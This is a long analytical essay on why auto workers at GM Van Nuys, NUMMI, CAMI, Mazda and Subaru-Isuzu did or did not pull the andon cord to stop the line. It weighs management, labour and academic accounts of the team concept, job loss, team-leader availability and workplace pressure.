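GM planned to introduce what it called the "team concept" at its Van Nuys plant, which made Chevrolet Camaros and Pontiac Firebirds. The plan put workers into small teams, abolished most job classifications and gave everyone the power to stop the line for a defect. In April 1986, while GM and the union were discussing it, the company decided to lay off 2,190 people. Analysts said the layoffs would push the union towards concessions (*GM Layoffs Expected to Boost Pressure on Union*, Los Angeles Times, 1986). GM also threatened to close the plant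 unless workers ratified the plan. They ratified it by 53% to 47% (Los Angeles Times, 1988). A GM spokesman said the vote only put Van Nuys in the running for new models (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

Some workers had little idea what they had voted for. Barbara Burns, a trustee of the union local, complained to the Los Angeles Times (1986) that nobody had explained the team concept clearly. The local was split, and when its president, Peter Beltran, called a news conference in April 1987 about his lawsuit against the plan, more than 300 members came to heckle him and cheer for the new system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM Workers at Van Nuys Clash Over Work Rules* (1987).

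GM began the new system at Van Nuys in May 1987, after giving workers at least seven days of classroom training, while new production workers at NUMMI received more than 250 hours in their first six months. By September, Van Nuys was 1,500 cars behind schedule, or about two days' production. GM had just closed the only other plant that made the same models. On 4 September the manager, Ernest Schaefer, wrote to all 4,000 employees that they were stopping the line too often and that GM was losing customers as a result.

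Later that month Schaefer answered questions from Crouch in *Team Concept*. Crouch asked about reports that team leaders had responded to the letter by telling people not to stop the line, whatever the defect. Schaefer said there was "absolutely no question" that supervisors and team leaders were telling their teams to run the line, though this was not what the company wanted. Crouch also asked about a rumour that workers were stopping the line on purpose. Schaefer thought there had probably been a little of that earlier, but nothing major, and that it had since stopped.

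Schaefer's account is the best evidence on Van Nuys because he gave it within weeks of the events and was admitting something that embarrassed him. He was not an opponent of the method either. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that he had previously run a Michigan plant that adopted it. By his account, workers did not refuse to use their new power to stop the line, but used it more than he thought the schedule could stand. He blamed most of the delay on complicated design changes to the 1988 models, which would also have given workers more faults to stop for. Top management's complaint about the number of stops then reached workers as an instruction not to stop the line at all.

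In early 1990 Chris Mathis, who installed brake lines at GM's Van Nuys plant, told the Los Angeles Times that management still discouraged workers from stopping the line to fix defects. He said management was too busy keeping the line moving to train his team in one another's jobs. Larry Barker, a welder, described a night when the plant ran out of panels for one side of the car. A supervisor spent 20 minutes trying to hammer a panel for the other side into place before sending everyone home. A leaked GM audit showed that only about 35% of the cars inspected in one month of the previous autumn needed no repairs at the end of the line, compared with 85% at NUMMI over 13 months. In 1987 workers had estimated the Van Nuys figure at between 20% and 50%, so the new system had brought no clear improvement on this measure.

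Workers did oppose the changes, but they objected to the team concept as a whole, and a worker could share their objections and still want to stop the line for a missing bolt. *Team Concept Must Go, GM Workers Warn* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reported that Beltran called the team concept an excuse to cut jobs and overload those who remained, and that he threatened a strike in July 1987. Workers with long service stood to lose the advantages of seniority. Auto workers elsewhere raised similar objections. At an October 1989 conference covered by Multinational Monitor (1990), they passed a resolution condemning the team concept as a device to make workers compete, eliminate jobs and weaken the union. The writers Mike Parker and Jane Slaughter called the whole system "management by stress".

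### Why the accounts of Van Nuys differ

Larry Spiegel, a GM manager who learned the system at NUMMI and tried to take it to Van Nuys, told National Public Radio in 2010 that too many people there were "convinced they didn't need to change", according to Lean Blog's *Lessons from NUMMI's Closing*. He added that GM had threatened to close the plant, but workers never believed it would.

Parker attacked the documentary of the same year in the Labor Notes article *'This American Life' on Auto Workers*. He says the programme described managers resisting Toyota's methods and workers electing militant union leaders, and he accused the producers of blaming workers for the industry's troubles. Parker calls the plant Southgate, which was another GM factory in Southern California, but he probably meant Van Nuys, the plant named in the radio report that Lean Blog quotes.

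Stephen Yokich, who headed the UAW's GM department, had offered a third explanation in 1990, saying that GM had picked the parts of the Japanese system it liked and left out the commitment not to lay people off. The reporter who wrote that year's comparison thought Japanese management, a divided union, job security and Toyota's growing sales might all have played a part.

Spiegel and Mathis can both be right, because they are partly answering different questions. Spiegel explains why people did not embrace the whole package, whereas Mathis explains why he did not stop the line when he saw a defect. Spiegel was also speaking after the plant had closed, which makes the workers' supposed refusal to believe it would close look more foolish than it was at the time. They had heard a threat to close the plant if they voted no, but nobody had promised to keep it open if they voted yes. The Los Angeles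 Times (1991) noted, when it reported the coming closure, that GM had never guaranteed the plant would stay open.

### Did losing their jobs change NUMMI's workers?

According to Parker, the documentary also said that the workers at the GM factory, unlike NUMMI's, had not been jobless for more than two years and so were not frightened enough to accept change. On this view, NUMMI owed its success less to Toyota's management than to its workers' long unemployment before Toyota arrived.

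There is good evidence that the displaced Fremont workers had suffered. Brown and Reich, cited by Adler, found that 40% were still unemployed at the end of 1983, and that those who had found jobs in other industries had taken pay cuts averaging about 40%. Bob Fernandez, a union official, told the Los Angeles Times that he once counted eight families living in campers in the union's parking lot.

Some workers thought fear of closure still motivated people years later. Carlos Romero, an assembly worker, told Adler that managers kept reminding people the plant could close. Another worker said he thought about that risk every day at work. George Nano, who chaired the union's bargaining committee, disagreed. He said the shutdown had made people more receptive, but if the old managers had returned, workers would have returned to their old ways too. Plenty of plants had closed and laid people off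 without improving in this way. Higashi granted that two years out of work had certainly changed attitudes, and claimed only that Toyota's treatment of people had helped.

Fear of unemployment plausibly explains why workers gave a demanding new system a chance, but it explains less well why they stopped the line. A frightened worker tries to do what the supervisor wants, so he will pull the cord only if he believes the supervisor wants him to. If he suspects otherwise, the same fear will keep him from pulling it. Job loss may therefore have made NUMMI's workers more responsive to management, for better or worse, in which case the two explanations depend on each other.

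Workers at Van Nuys also faced the threat of unemployment, but they lacked the protection that NUMMI's workers had. When sales fell in 1987 and 1988, NUMMI slowed its line until it had 264 more workers than it needed, but it laid off nobody and put the extra workers into training and improvement projects. Bob Contreras, who had spent 20 years with GM, said this convinced people who had doubted the company's no-layoff policy. In January 1988, during the same slump, GM planned to halve the working hours of 3,800 people at Van Nuys through work-sharing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM to Cut Hours of 3,800 Van Nuys Workers by 50%*. After the plan was defeated, GM had to break up and rearrange some of the new teams.

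Several comparisons could help to separate the effect of job loss from that of management:

- **Fremont workers who went to other GM plants.** The 2,500 or so who moved to cities such as St. Louis and Kansas City had also lost their jobs, but they returned to GM's management. If fear was enough, they should have become unusually careful workers there. The test would be imperfect, because many had spent less time unemployed.

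- **New workers at NUMMI.** The plant hired some 2,100 people after 1986, many of them for a truck line that opened in 1991. If the memory of the shutdown had sustained the system, it should have weakened as they arrived. Adler and colleagues did find more tension and fewer team meetings, but quality and efficiency kept improving. This counts against job loss as the lasting cause, although well-paid factory work was still scarce around Fremont and the newcomers had reason to fear losing it too.

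- **Other unionised plants with a version of Toyota's system.** Parker suggests Mazda in Michigan, CAMI in Ontario and Diamond-Star in Illinois. Mazda's plant fell into open conflict, which Wilms and colleagues attribute to the company's failure to prepare the ground with its workers. They rely largely on a book by two journalists with limited access to the plant, and do not say how many of its workers had been unemployed.

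Quality ratings and attendance would be poor measures for any of these comparisons, since both depend on many things besides the cord. A better record would include who pulled the cord, how long each person had been out of work before being hired, whether the fault was real, and what the supervisor did next. Neither Adler nor the UCLA team reports such a record.

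## The view that workers stop the line when help comes quickly

One explanation for why workers don't pull the stop cord is that nothing useful happens when they do. Mark Graban writes on Lean Blog that the cord's power lies in "what workers believed would happen after they pulled it". In the plants he criticises, managers install the cord but keep supervisors busy making parts, writing reports or sitting in meetings, and they treat every interruption as a failure to meet the production target. Workers there stop using the cord and the light, even though both still work.

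On this view, workers who hesitate have judged their workplace correctly. They will pull the cord if they have a clear standard for the job, a signal that is easy to use, and quick help from somebody who doesn't blame them. Proponents most often cite NUMMI, because most of its workers had come from GM Fremont. Many proponents worked for Toyota or teach its methods, so they know the system well but also have reasons to think well of it.

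### Shook's promise

John Shook makes the best-known case for this view in MIT Sloan Management Review. He argues that a company that wants workers to find problems owes them the means to do so. At NUMMI, this included a promise that a team leader would come within the job cycle. Workers there knew what counted as a problem, how to report it, and what would happen next.

In 1995, near Detroit, Shook saw a worker fit a wrong part. The worker had only a red button 30 paces away and no assurance that help would come quickly. He did nothing, and Shook writes that nobody else ever knew. Shook contrasts this with Toyota's process, in which mistakes are hard to make, easy to notice and easy to report during normal work, and the response is consistent.

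The incident fits the view, but it doesn't show whether the walk or the supervisor's response mattered more. Walking 30 paces and back takes about half a minute, so on a line with a one-minute cycle he would have been late for the next car even if the supervisor had been kind. An overhead cord would have saved him the walk, but he would still have had to face the supervisor. An auto worker writing in NOW Toronto's *Killing time* describes a similarly hostile response, warning that anyone who hits the red button can expect an "inquisition" by blue-shirted managers. The worker adds that everyone has had to stop the line at some point, so a hostile response evidently doesn't prevent all stops.

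Shook also argues that managers should change what people do first and let their attitudes follow. Companies usually try to change how employees think and hope that they will then act differently. Edgar Schein of MIT, who did much to popularise the idea of corporate culture, likewise taught that managers can't change a culture by working on it directly. Applied to the cord, this means a plant need not wait for workers to trust their managers. It has to respond well when they pull the cord, and trust should grow as a result.

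Someone still has to pull the cord before seeing help come. NUMMI had already shown its team leaders the system working in Japan, and it made pulling the cord an obligation, which gave doubtful workers a reason to try it. But UCLA researchers who worked on the line about five years after the start-up still met people who avoided stopping it out of old habit. Either five years of getting help had not been enough to persuade these workers, or they had not always received good help when they pulled the cord.

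"Without blame" also needs some qualification. Trainees at Takaoka admired the "five whys", the practice of asking why until they reached a problem's root cause, and told Shook that they were used to the "five whos" at home. But the Takaoka trainers called people out, "loud and clear", for repeating a mistake. A worker who had made the same error twice might well hesitate to report it.

Toyota also protected workers by keeping the power to hire and fire away from their immediate supervisors. NUMMI's managers, however, included production supervisors in hiring interviews, over the objections of Toyota's personnel managers in Japan. Shook at first agreed with NUMMI but later sided with Toyota. The team leaders who first answered a pull at NUMMI were less of a threat than a supervisor, since they were hourly union members and, according to Adler and colleagues, had no supervisory responsibilities.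 This may matter as much as how quickly they arrived, because a superintendent who came in ten seconds would not necessarily make the next worker more willing to pull the cord.

### Who answers the call

Takehiko Harada, quoted on Lean Blog, says someone at Toyota once asked Taiichi Ohno how to define standardised work for the people who support a line. An assembly worker repeats the same steps every cycle, but a team leader can't know where the next problem will occur. Ohno's answer, which Harada shortened to "When it flashes, go," was that once the andon flashed, they should start moving to fix the problem.

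Harada warns managers against giving team leaders routine production work just because no light is flashing. A leader doing that work will answer calls late, the worker who called will fall further behind, and the unsolved problem will create another. When there are no calls, the leader should investigate the causes of earlier ones.

In the afterword to *Management Lessons from Taiichi Ohno*, Harada calls himself a "missionary" for the Toyota system. He joined the company in 1968, too late to have seen the first andon, but later headed its machine department and worked in the division that spread the system to other plants. He is a good authority on what Toyota expected of team leaders, though less so on how often they met those expectations.

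Harada's rule makes more sense given that most calls come from workers who are running late. Michael Ballé (2015), in *How and Where Should I Start Using Andons?*, recalls that this was the reason for nearly every pull he saw on Toyota lines. The team leader took over a small part of the job until the worker was back in rhythm. Ballé saw a real doubt about the quality of a part only once. Many companies that try to set up an andon treat it as an emergency button, for use only when there is a "real" problem, so a worker has to decide whether his problem is serious enough before he calls for help. Ballé, who has studied these methods for decades, had seen only a couple of real andons developed outside Toyota, so there are few places to test the view.

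Two Harvard Business School professors, Spear and Bowen (1999), give the most systematic version of this view in *Decoding the DNA of the Toyota Production System*. They report on a four-year study of more than 40 plants in the United States, Europe and Japan, only some of which used Toyota's system. They conclude that Toyota follows four unwritten rules, which its workers often can't articulate. The second rule requires every request, including one for help, to specify who makes it, who answers it, what form it takes and how soon the answer must come.

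Their example is a worker in Kentucky who installs the right front seat of a Camry in seven tasks over 55 seconds. Marks divide the floor of his work area into tenths. If he passes the sixth mark, 33 seconds into the cycle, and is still on task 4, which he should have finished at 31 seconds, he and his team leader can both see that he is behind. He must ask for help at once, and one designated person must respond immediately and solve the problem within the 55 seconds. If she can't, she asks her own designated helper. In some plants this chain has three to five links and ends with the plant manager.

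In most other plants, any supervisor can answer any call. Toyota's objection, according to Spear and Bowen, is that "when something is everyone's problem it becomes no one's problem". They also criticise the common advice to try to solve a problem alone before asking for help. Workers who follow it decide for themselves when to call, and information about the cause may disappear before anyone else hears of the problem. Requiring workers to call at once removes that decision, over which they might otherwise hesitate.

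When help doesn't arrive in time, Toyota treats this as evidence of a flaw in how help is organized. The signal may be ambiguous, or the helper may have too many calls or too little skill. Managers can then change the signal, train the helper or make the team smaller. This is a demanding way to keep Shook's promise, and it makes the view more specific than a general call for supportive leadership.

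Spear and Bowen don't compare how often workers asked for help in the plants with and without the system, so their study is better evidence of the system's design than of its effect on workers' willingness to pull the cord. They also disclose that much of the research came from one author's five months on a Toyota team that was promoting the system at a supplier.

### Standards that workers help to write

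A worker can't report a departure from normal unless he knows what normal is. Adler argues that whether detailed standards make people less willing to speak up depends on who writes them and why. Managers can use detailed procedures to enforce compliance from workers they regard as irresponsible, or to help people who share a goal learn what is going wrong. He calls an organisation that does the latter a "learning bureaucracy".

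GM Fremont had 82 industrial engineers, while NUMMI had none to set work methods. Joel Smith, a UAW representative, told Adler that in most plants an engineer designed a job in an office, the foreman nodded and redesigned it, and the worker nodded to the foreman and did it his own way. With jobs done this way, nobody could say with confidence that a car had departed from the standard. At NUMMI, team members timed one another with a stopwatch, broke the best performance into small parts and improved each part. The team leader then compared the result with the other shift's method, and they settled on one. Ted Holman, a team leader in the body shop, told Adler, "We run the plant – and if it's not running right, we stop it."

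The new standards also left workers less time to deal with trouble on their own. Jobs at NUMMI filled about 57 seconds of every 60, compared with about 45 at GM Fremont. An experienced worker at Fremont might have had 15 seconds to deal with a stubborn bolt, but at NUMMI he had three before he had to call for help or let the fault go. Tighter standardisation therefore increases a plant's need for someone who is free to help.

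Some workers told Adler that NUMMI fell short of this. Lamar Huntzinger, who worked in assembly, said his standard often left out tasks such as fetching parts from a bin or replacing a broken tool. When he complained that his job was overloaded, he was told to get used to it. A worker with an overloaded job is routinely late, so he can no longer use lateness to judge when to pull the cord. Bob Silva, the team leader from the People's Caucus, said there would be "hell to pay" for stopping the line, and that team leaders were too busy helping get the job done to improve it.

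Adler had asked the union's opposition to help him find dissenters, and he acknowledges that he may not have heard every view. These complaints fit his argument, because both men liked the idea of the system and objected to how management applied it. But the complaints make it harder to use NUMMI as proof of what happens when help is reliable, since some people there said help was not reliable.

A reply to Adler and Cole in *Point/Counterpoint*, an exchange about NUMMI and Volvo's Uddevalla plant, also objects that they presented no data on actual learning, which has to be studied over time. Adler and colleagues later reported some data over time: the average number of improvement suggestions per NUMMI worker fell from 4.6 in 1992 to 3.2 in 1996. In some areas there was less left to improve, but one worker refused to submit any more suggestions, except about safety, because the company had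 never rewarded her team for some that it had used. She spoke up less after a disappointing response, but her example doesn't show whether workers treat the cord the same way.

### When the team leader is filling in

If prompt help makes workers willing to pull the cord, they should pull it less often when their team leader is doing somebody else's job. NUMMI would have been a good place to test this because its team leaders filled in for missing workers, as the plant had no roving replacements. Adler (1996), in *Teams at NUMMI*, reports that the plant expected leaders to spend about 40% of their time on the line covering for absent or reassigned workers. NUMMI thus planned for a situation close to the one Harada warned against.

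Team leaders' ability to help quickly depended on attendance, because they also filled in for absent workers. In a team of six, each percentage point of absence takes up about 6% of the leader's time. NUMMI's unscheduled absence rate of about 3% in 1993 would have taken up 18%, and the industry average of about 9% would have taken up 54%. At GM Fremont's 20%, an average of more than one person would have been missing from each team, enough to take up all of the leader's time.

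Absences also cluster on certain days. Bill Childs, the head of personnel, wrote in 1994 that NUMMI had lost two days of production in eight months because absences had delayed the start of the line, particularly on Mondays and Fridays. On those days several neighbouring team leaders were probably working on the line at once, so they could not easily cover for one another.

A good test of this prediction would take the faults that a worker could have noticed at the station and compare the share that led to a pull when the leader was free with the share when the leader was filling in. Counting pulls by day of the week would not be enough, because more things go wrong when people do unfamiliar jobs, and pulls could rise on a Monday even if each worker had become less willing to call. Adler and his co-authors do not report the two shares, so the prediction remains untested at NUMMI.

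Adler and colleagues report that help got worse under pressure. In 1992 Adler thought that group leaders' habit of cancelling pulls without looking at the problem had been temporary. Four years later, he described it as something they sometimes did when production pressure rose. A union official told Adler and colleagues that management had kept staffing so lean that group leaders were "way overburdened" and had no time for health and safety. This is decent evidence that delivery pressure weakens the response to a pull, but it doesn't show how workers reacted.

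NUMMI's early years were also an easy test in one respect, because weak sales left the plant with more workers than it needed just as Adler was beginning his research. Adler conceded that there was no evidence yet of how the plant would cope with a more demanding schedule.

### Paying people to be available

The view gives managers clear instructions, but it doesn't explain why a firm that is behind on deliveries would keep following them. The accounts show a team leader's wages every week but not the defects that the leader's quick answers prevented. Harada's advice to investigate earlier calls gives the leader useful work in quiet periods, but a leader who does this well will receive fewer calls and look even less necessary. A manager who is short of people is then likely to reassign that leader.

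Graban responds on Lean Blog that a plant loses time to stops either way, whether in seconds and minutes or in weeks. He contrasts Toyota's brief stops with a truck plant in Sterling Heights, which had to halt production to work through a backlog of trucks it had already built wrong. That is a good reason to keep the leader free, if managers can foresee the longer stop and will still be responsible for it when it comes. A manager who puts the leader on the line gets cars today, while the repairs come later and perhaps out of someone else's budget.

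## The view that the cord puts pressure on the worker who pulls it

Mike Parker and Jane Slaughter think a manager who is short of people and puts the team leader on the line is following Toyota's rules, even though he appears to be breaking them. Parker was an industrial electrician and Slaughter a staff writer for Labor Notes. In 1988 they published *Choosing Sides*, a book for union members whose employers were adopting the Japanese "team concept". In an excerpt from the book, *Management's "Ideal" Concept* (1989), they call the system "management by stress". In their account, companies deliberately run these plants with too few people and too little time, and managers use the cord and the lights to see who cannot keep up. A worker who understands this has good reason not to pull the cord, even if help would come at once.

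Parker and Slaughter (1989), in *Dealing With Good Management*, call the system "efficient and extremely productive" but say that the gains come at the workers' expense. They write openly as advocates and want unions to defend working conditions even where this lowers productivity. Their evidence comes from a production manual by Yasuhiro Monden that NUMMI's managers treated as their bible, from General Motors' internal documents and videotapes, and from interviews with workers at NUMMI and at Mazda's plant in Flat Rock, Michigan.

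### Removing slack until the lights turn yellow

Parker and Slaughter say that managers under the new system look for and remove the spare parts and workers that protected traditional American plants. In their simplified example, an andon board shows a green, yellow or red light for each station. A traditional manager would want to see only green. Under management by stress, a station that is always green has more people or time than it needs, so managers speed up the line or take a worker away until the weakest stations turn yellow and a few turn red. They fix the red stations, then speed up the line or remove workers again. Slaughter (1990), in *Management by Stress*, adds that managers want yellow lights but dislike red ones as much as their predecessors did, because a stopped line still means lost production.

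Monden gives the example of a six-person line with a one-minute cycle, where five people are busy for the whole minute and the sixth, worker F, is idle for 45 seconds. Sharing this idle time equally would give each person 7.5 seconds to recover in every cycle. Monden advises against this because everyone would slow down to fill the time and would resist when the manager came to revise the jobs again. He would leave F with all 45 idle seconds and look for ways to shorten each of the other jobs by three seconds. The other five workers could then take on F's remaining 15 seconds of work, and the line would need only five people. Parker and Slaughter comment, "Good-bye, Mr. F", though NUMMI's no-layoff policy would have kept F employed after he lost his place on the team.

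Monden openly recommends all this, so the removal of slack is not in dispute. The example does not fully support the claim that managers want the whole board to hover between green and yellow. The NUMMI manager who distrusted a line with no downtime was worried about hidden defects, while Parker and Slaughter think managers are looking for hidden slack. To tell which a manager is looking for, one would watch whether he responds to a quiet week by inspecting the cars more closely or by taking a worker off the team.

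The two sides also disagree about who is supposed to feel the stress. A reply to Adler and Cole in *Point/Counterpoint* cites the Japanese scholar M. Nomura, who reports that Taiichi Ohno called his method of improvement an "embarrassing system" because it continually embarrassed managers and supervisors. Parker and Slaughter think the worker under the yellow light ends up embarrassed instead.

### Four choices for a worker who falls behind

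Jobs in these plants leave almost no spare time, so a worker who loses a few seconds cannot easily make them up. Parker and Slaughter list four things she can do and find a drawback in each.

1. She can stop the line. The lights and chimes show everyone which station is responsible, and the group leader is likely to arrive in a bad mood.

2. She can follow the car past her station and finish the job there, which workers call working "into the hole". She is already working at full speed, so she will struggle to get back, and she may upset the timing of the worker whose space she has entered.

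3. She can call the team leader. While the leader helps her, nobody else on the team can get help or leave the line to see a nurse, and her teammates may resent it.

4. She can let the car go unfinished. The next worker is certain to pull the cord on seeing the fault, because he gets a rest and somebody else gets the blame. She is now known to have fallen behind and to have passed on bad work too.

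In their view, the only option left to workers is to do whatever it takes to keep up without mistakes. They report that some NUMMI workers came in early or worked through part of their breaks to prepare parts, which amounted to free overtime for the company.

The list separates stopping the line from calling the team leader, though in Toyota's design the line stops if the call doesn't solve the problem. The two still have different drawbacks, since a call takes up the time of a leader whom teammates need, while a stop brings the group leader.

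The fourth choice implies, though Parker and Slaughter do not say so, that fear should suppress only the pulls that show a worker's own lateness. If a worker can pull the cord for someone else's mistake "at no cost", pulls for faults from upstream should continue as usual. The cord would then still work as a check on defects but fail as a call for help. That failure would be serious, since Ballé found that nearly every pull he saw on Toyota lines came from a worker who was running late.

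### What workers gave up for the cord

At the Big Three, engineers decided how much work each job contained, and the union could file grievances and strike over their decisions. The contract stopped the company from disciplining anyone who fell behind while working at a "normal pace". At NUMMI, a group leader could change a job without the union's involvement. A worker who objected could not file a grievance, but could appeal to a committee of two managers and two union representatives. Supporters of the new system said the old procedures were unnecessary because an overloaded worker could pull the cord.

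Parker and Slaughter object that the union traded a right its members could exercise together for one that each worker had to exercise alone, in front of everybody. Adler and colleagues, who were more sympathetic to NUMMI, confirm that the union gave up the right to strike over work standards and over health and safety. Whether this was a bad trade is a matter of judgement, but the old rights had done little for a worker who found a fault. By Parker and Slaughter's own account, nobody at the Big Three stopped the line "unless someone was dying".

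They also think workers could make the cord powerful by using it together. With so little stock between stations, a department whose members all pulled the cord could show that the line was too fast or that they needed replacements for absent colleagues. Management can deal with one person who pulls too often but would struggle with a whole department. Something similar happened at GM's Van Nuys plant. According to Slaughter, some team leaders there stopped the line after management ignored their requests for more workers. After the plant manager's letter about excessive stops, teams spent much of their meetings going over when a stop was acceptable.

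### The filmed worker at Mazda

A worker at Flat Rock told Parker and Slaughter about a colleague who had a hard day and pulled the cord several times. The next day several managers came to watch her and set up a video camera to record her work. She began working further and further past her station, until she fell off the end of a two-foot platform and hurt her ankle. Managers told her the accident was her own fault because she had not pulled the cord when she fell behind.

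The pulls, the camera, the fall and the blame are reported only second-hand, by an unnamed colleague, and without Mazda's side. Slaughter repeats the account in her 1990 article, but it is still one case. The link between the camera and the fall is an inference. Managers may have been trying to find out what was wrong with the job, as Ohno wanted supervisors to do when a worker kept stopping. If so, they would probably have changed the job, but the account mentions no change. Whatever their purpose, the day after the woman asked for help, she found several managers there and a camera pointed at her. Her colleagues could see this too, and few of them would have asked what the film was for.

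The managers' last remark shows a problem with making it an obligation to pull the cord. At NUMMI, calling it an obligation was meant to reassure workers that the company really wanted them to stop the line. But it also lets the company hold a worker responsible for whatever follows if she doesn't pull. By this account, the woman at Mazda was blamed for not pulling the cord, even though she had come under suspicion when she did pull it.

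### Start-up and full speed

Parker and Slaughter write that the cord seems to work for everyone while a plant is building its first cars. Workers get help with unfamiliar jobs, managers find out what is wrong with the line, and quality stays high. Once engineers and team leaders have refined each job many times, management assumes that workers can do it in the time allowed. A worker who still cannot do it has to prove that the fault is not hers. By then the line is running at full speed with almost no stock, so each stop also costs more.

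Parker and Slaughter support this with a NUMMI rule that allowed warnings, suspensions and dismissal for "failure to maintain satisfactory production levels". The rule shows that the company could punish slow work, but not that it punished people for pulling the cord. The presumption of fault is their reading of what workers told them.

The change over time helps to reconcile some conflicting testimony. In a videotape that General Motors made for its managers in 1985, a NUMMI manager tells workers that under GM everyone "became unglued" when the line stopped, but that "we don't get unglued here". Parker and Slaughter answer that supervisors do become unglued once the line is up to speed. Both could be true, because the manager was speaking at a time when his critics agree that the cord worked. NUMMI had built its first car only in December 1984 and did not have a full second shift until the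 end of 1986.

### CAMI, Subaru-Isuzu and Mazda

The best evidence for a change after start-up comes from CAMI, a joint venture of General Motors and Suzuki in Ontario. Rinehart, Huxley and Robertson (1994), in *Worker Commitment and Labour Management Relations under Lean Production at CAMI*, followed the plant for two years, from its opening period to a strike in 1992. They worked with a research group of the Canadian Auto Workers, the plant's union. They had unusual access to the shop floor and interviewed a random sample of workers, so their study depends less on volunteers with a grievance than most accounts of these plants do.

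At first the atmosphere at CAMI was fairly relaxed and relations were good. When production reached full volume, work became more intense, cycle times fell and dissatisfaction rose. Rinehart and colleagues found more scepticism about the company's values in each round of interviews, and the number of workers who showed no symbolic commitment to CAMI almost doubled. Fewer people took part in quality circles, suggestion schemes and team meetings. Grievances, slowdowns and refusals to accept assignments increased. Workers eventually called the place "just another car factory", according to the description of the researchers' later book on 49th Shelf, a Canadian books site.

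These findings closely match Parker and Slaughter's timing, but they concern commitment and conflict. They show that people became less willing to give the company voluntary help. Pulling the cord can also help the worker, though, and a resentful worker might pull it more often to get a rest.

The workers at CAMI struck for five weeks in September and October 1992, stopping the whole plant. Pay mattered, but the researchers think the organisation of work mattered more. The settlement limited production standards and the pace of work, let workers elect their team leaders for a trial year, and created mobile crews to fill in for absent workers. Parker and Slaughter had called such "flying squads" the obvious remedy that management by stress ruled out.

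The sociologist Laurie Graham worked for six months as a hidden participant observer at Subaru-Isuzu, a non-union plant in Indiana, and describes the work in her dissertation, *Production control*. Managers and workers did not know she was a researcher, so they could not adjust their behaviour for her, but she saw only part of the plant and her notes are hard to check. She identified seven components of management's control over workers, some technical and some social, starting with the selection process before hiring. Graham's later book, as Vidal summarises it in *Manufacturing Empowerment?*, attributes workers' conformity to constant monitoring among peers and team leaders.

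Graham's findings are relevant to the cord because this peer pressure accounts for much of what the worker stands to lose in three of Parker and Slaughter's four choices. They also suggest that the bad habits of old GM workers don't explain the pressure, since Subaru-Isuzu chose its workforce carefully. Graham interprets the pressure as a system of control, but a supporter of Toyota's methods could describe the same behaviour as teammates looking out for the quality of one another's work.

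Vidal himself interviewed 27 workers and 10 managers in six plants in the American Midwest between 2002 and 2004, and saw little sign of managers trying to control workers' beliefs. But he found that plants could improve their performance considerably without giving workers much power. He separates "nominal" empowerment, in which workers get new responsibilities and can offer opinions, from "substantive" empowerment, in which they also have authority to change how the work runs. By that standard, a worker who may stop the line but can't change the overloaded job that made her late has only nominal empowerment.

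The journalists Joseph and Suzy Fucini wrote the best-known account of Flat Rock. David Graulich's review of their book, also titled *Working for the Japanese*, notes that Mazda hoped to create a "third-culture plant" there, staffed by members of the United Auto Workers and run by Japanese and Americans together. The Fucinis were outsiders with limited access, but a human resource manager later confirmed that things had gone badly, telling Christian Berggren, who wrote the reply in *Point/Counterpoint*, in May 1993 that the plant had "a very unhappy workforce". The admission is more credible because it went against the company's interest, but it does not show what workers did when they fell behind.

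Mazda, CAMI and NUMMI used the same approach to production control and job design, yet workers at NUMMI were much less hostile. Berggren thought that NUMMI's management must account for part of the difference, which complicates the critique. Rinehart and colleagues argue that CAMI's problems came from applying the whole system, not from applying it badly or in part, and that NUMMI was less different from the other two plants than people suggested.

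### Ninety per cent satisfied

NUMMI's workers provide the strongest reply to the critics. Adler agreed with Parker and Slaughter that workers there worked harder than they had at GM Fremont, but nobody he met disputed that they preferred NUMMI. Adler and colleagues report that when researchers asked workers whether they would move to a GM plant across the street, all said no. In the company's attitude surveys, held every two years, the share of team members satisfied with their jobs rose to 90% in 1991 and hardly changed in 1993 or 1995.

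The survey results are hard to attribute to a few enthusiasts. The share of people who did not take part rose from under 5% to over 8% in 1995, but even if all of them were unhappy, more than four-fifths of team members were satisfied. When the company asked team members about their concerns, they ranked favouritism first and communications second. If fear and exhaustion were widespread at the plant, workers might have been expected to name different concerns.

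But a satisfied worker is not necessarily willing to pull the cord. NUMMI paid far better than other jobs open to its workers, and one team member told Adler and colleagues that "the money and benefits are excellent". Workers may avoid drawing attention to themselves because they value the job highly. Parker and Slaughter found in their interviews that workers worried most about the plant closing. The surveys are therefore evidence against the broad claim that workers found the system intolerable, but hardly any evidence against the narrower claim that the cord puts pressure on the worker who pulls it.

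Adler's interviews offer a little evidence on fear. Because managers were going to review his transcripts, he offered pseudonyms to Carlos Romero and Lamar Huntzinger, two critics from the union's opposition. They declined, saying, "Management already knows what we think." At least some workers, then, could criticise the company under their own names. But these two had the support of an organised caucus, which a worker who has fallen four seconds behind does not have.

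By the mid-1990s, Adler and colleagues heard enthusiastic praise for NUMMI much less often. Absence had risen only slightly, turnover was still low and quality was still improving, but many workers now talked about promises that management had not kept. A dispute about injuries did the most to reduce their trust.

### The 1993 model change at NUMMI

In August 1992 NUMMI began building its 1993 models after closing for only one week. Workers started with four or five cars a day and stopped after each to see what had gone wrong. As they solved the problems, the plant increased the pace, and jobs that had been easy at low speed turned out to be overloaded.

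This launch went worse than usual. NUMMI had added 36 new suppliers, some drawings lacked changes that engineers in Japan had already made, and only two of the 34 people on the team that planned the line had been through a major model change before. Parts that should have snapped into place in 10 seconds took 20 or 30. On a 60-second cycle, one such part was enough to make a worker late on every car. Adler and colleagues note that these delays could stop the line repeatedly.

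Many workers pushed, wrenched and jerked the parts into place. This let them keep up without turning on the andon light, but it strained their hands and shoulders. NUMMI had also suspended job rotation until everyone had mastered one job, so the same people repeated the same movements all day. In the month after production began, 12% more workers missed work because of injury or illness than a year earlier. Gary Convis, who ran manufacturing, described a vicious cycle. Team leaders had to fill in for absent workers, so they could not free others to learn a second job, which delayed rotation and led to more injuries.

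Workers hesitated to report injuries for much the same reasons that Parker and Slaughter give for not pulling the cord. Some managers concentrated on catching people who faked injuries, and stories about fakers made workers suspicious of one another. People put off reporting pain because they feared that managers or teammates would call them shirkers, and some got worse as a result. Like a cord pull, an injury report makes one person's difficulty public and causes extra work for the team. Adler and colleagues broadly admired NUMMI, so their account of this reluctance is more convincing than the same account from the plant's opponents would be.

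In October the union called in California's workplace safety agency, Cal-OSHA. The agency issued two "serious" citations in January 1993, finding that NUMMI had not properly assessed the physical hazards of the new jobs and had been slow to correct them. NUMMI appealed, then settled a year later by agreeing to more monitoring, training and staff. The 1994 union contract added a procedure for resolving health and safety problems and a union representative for ergonomics (the fitting of jobs to the body).

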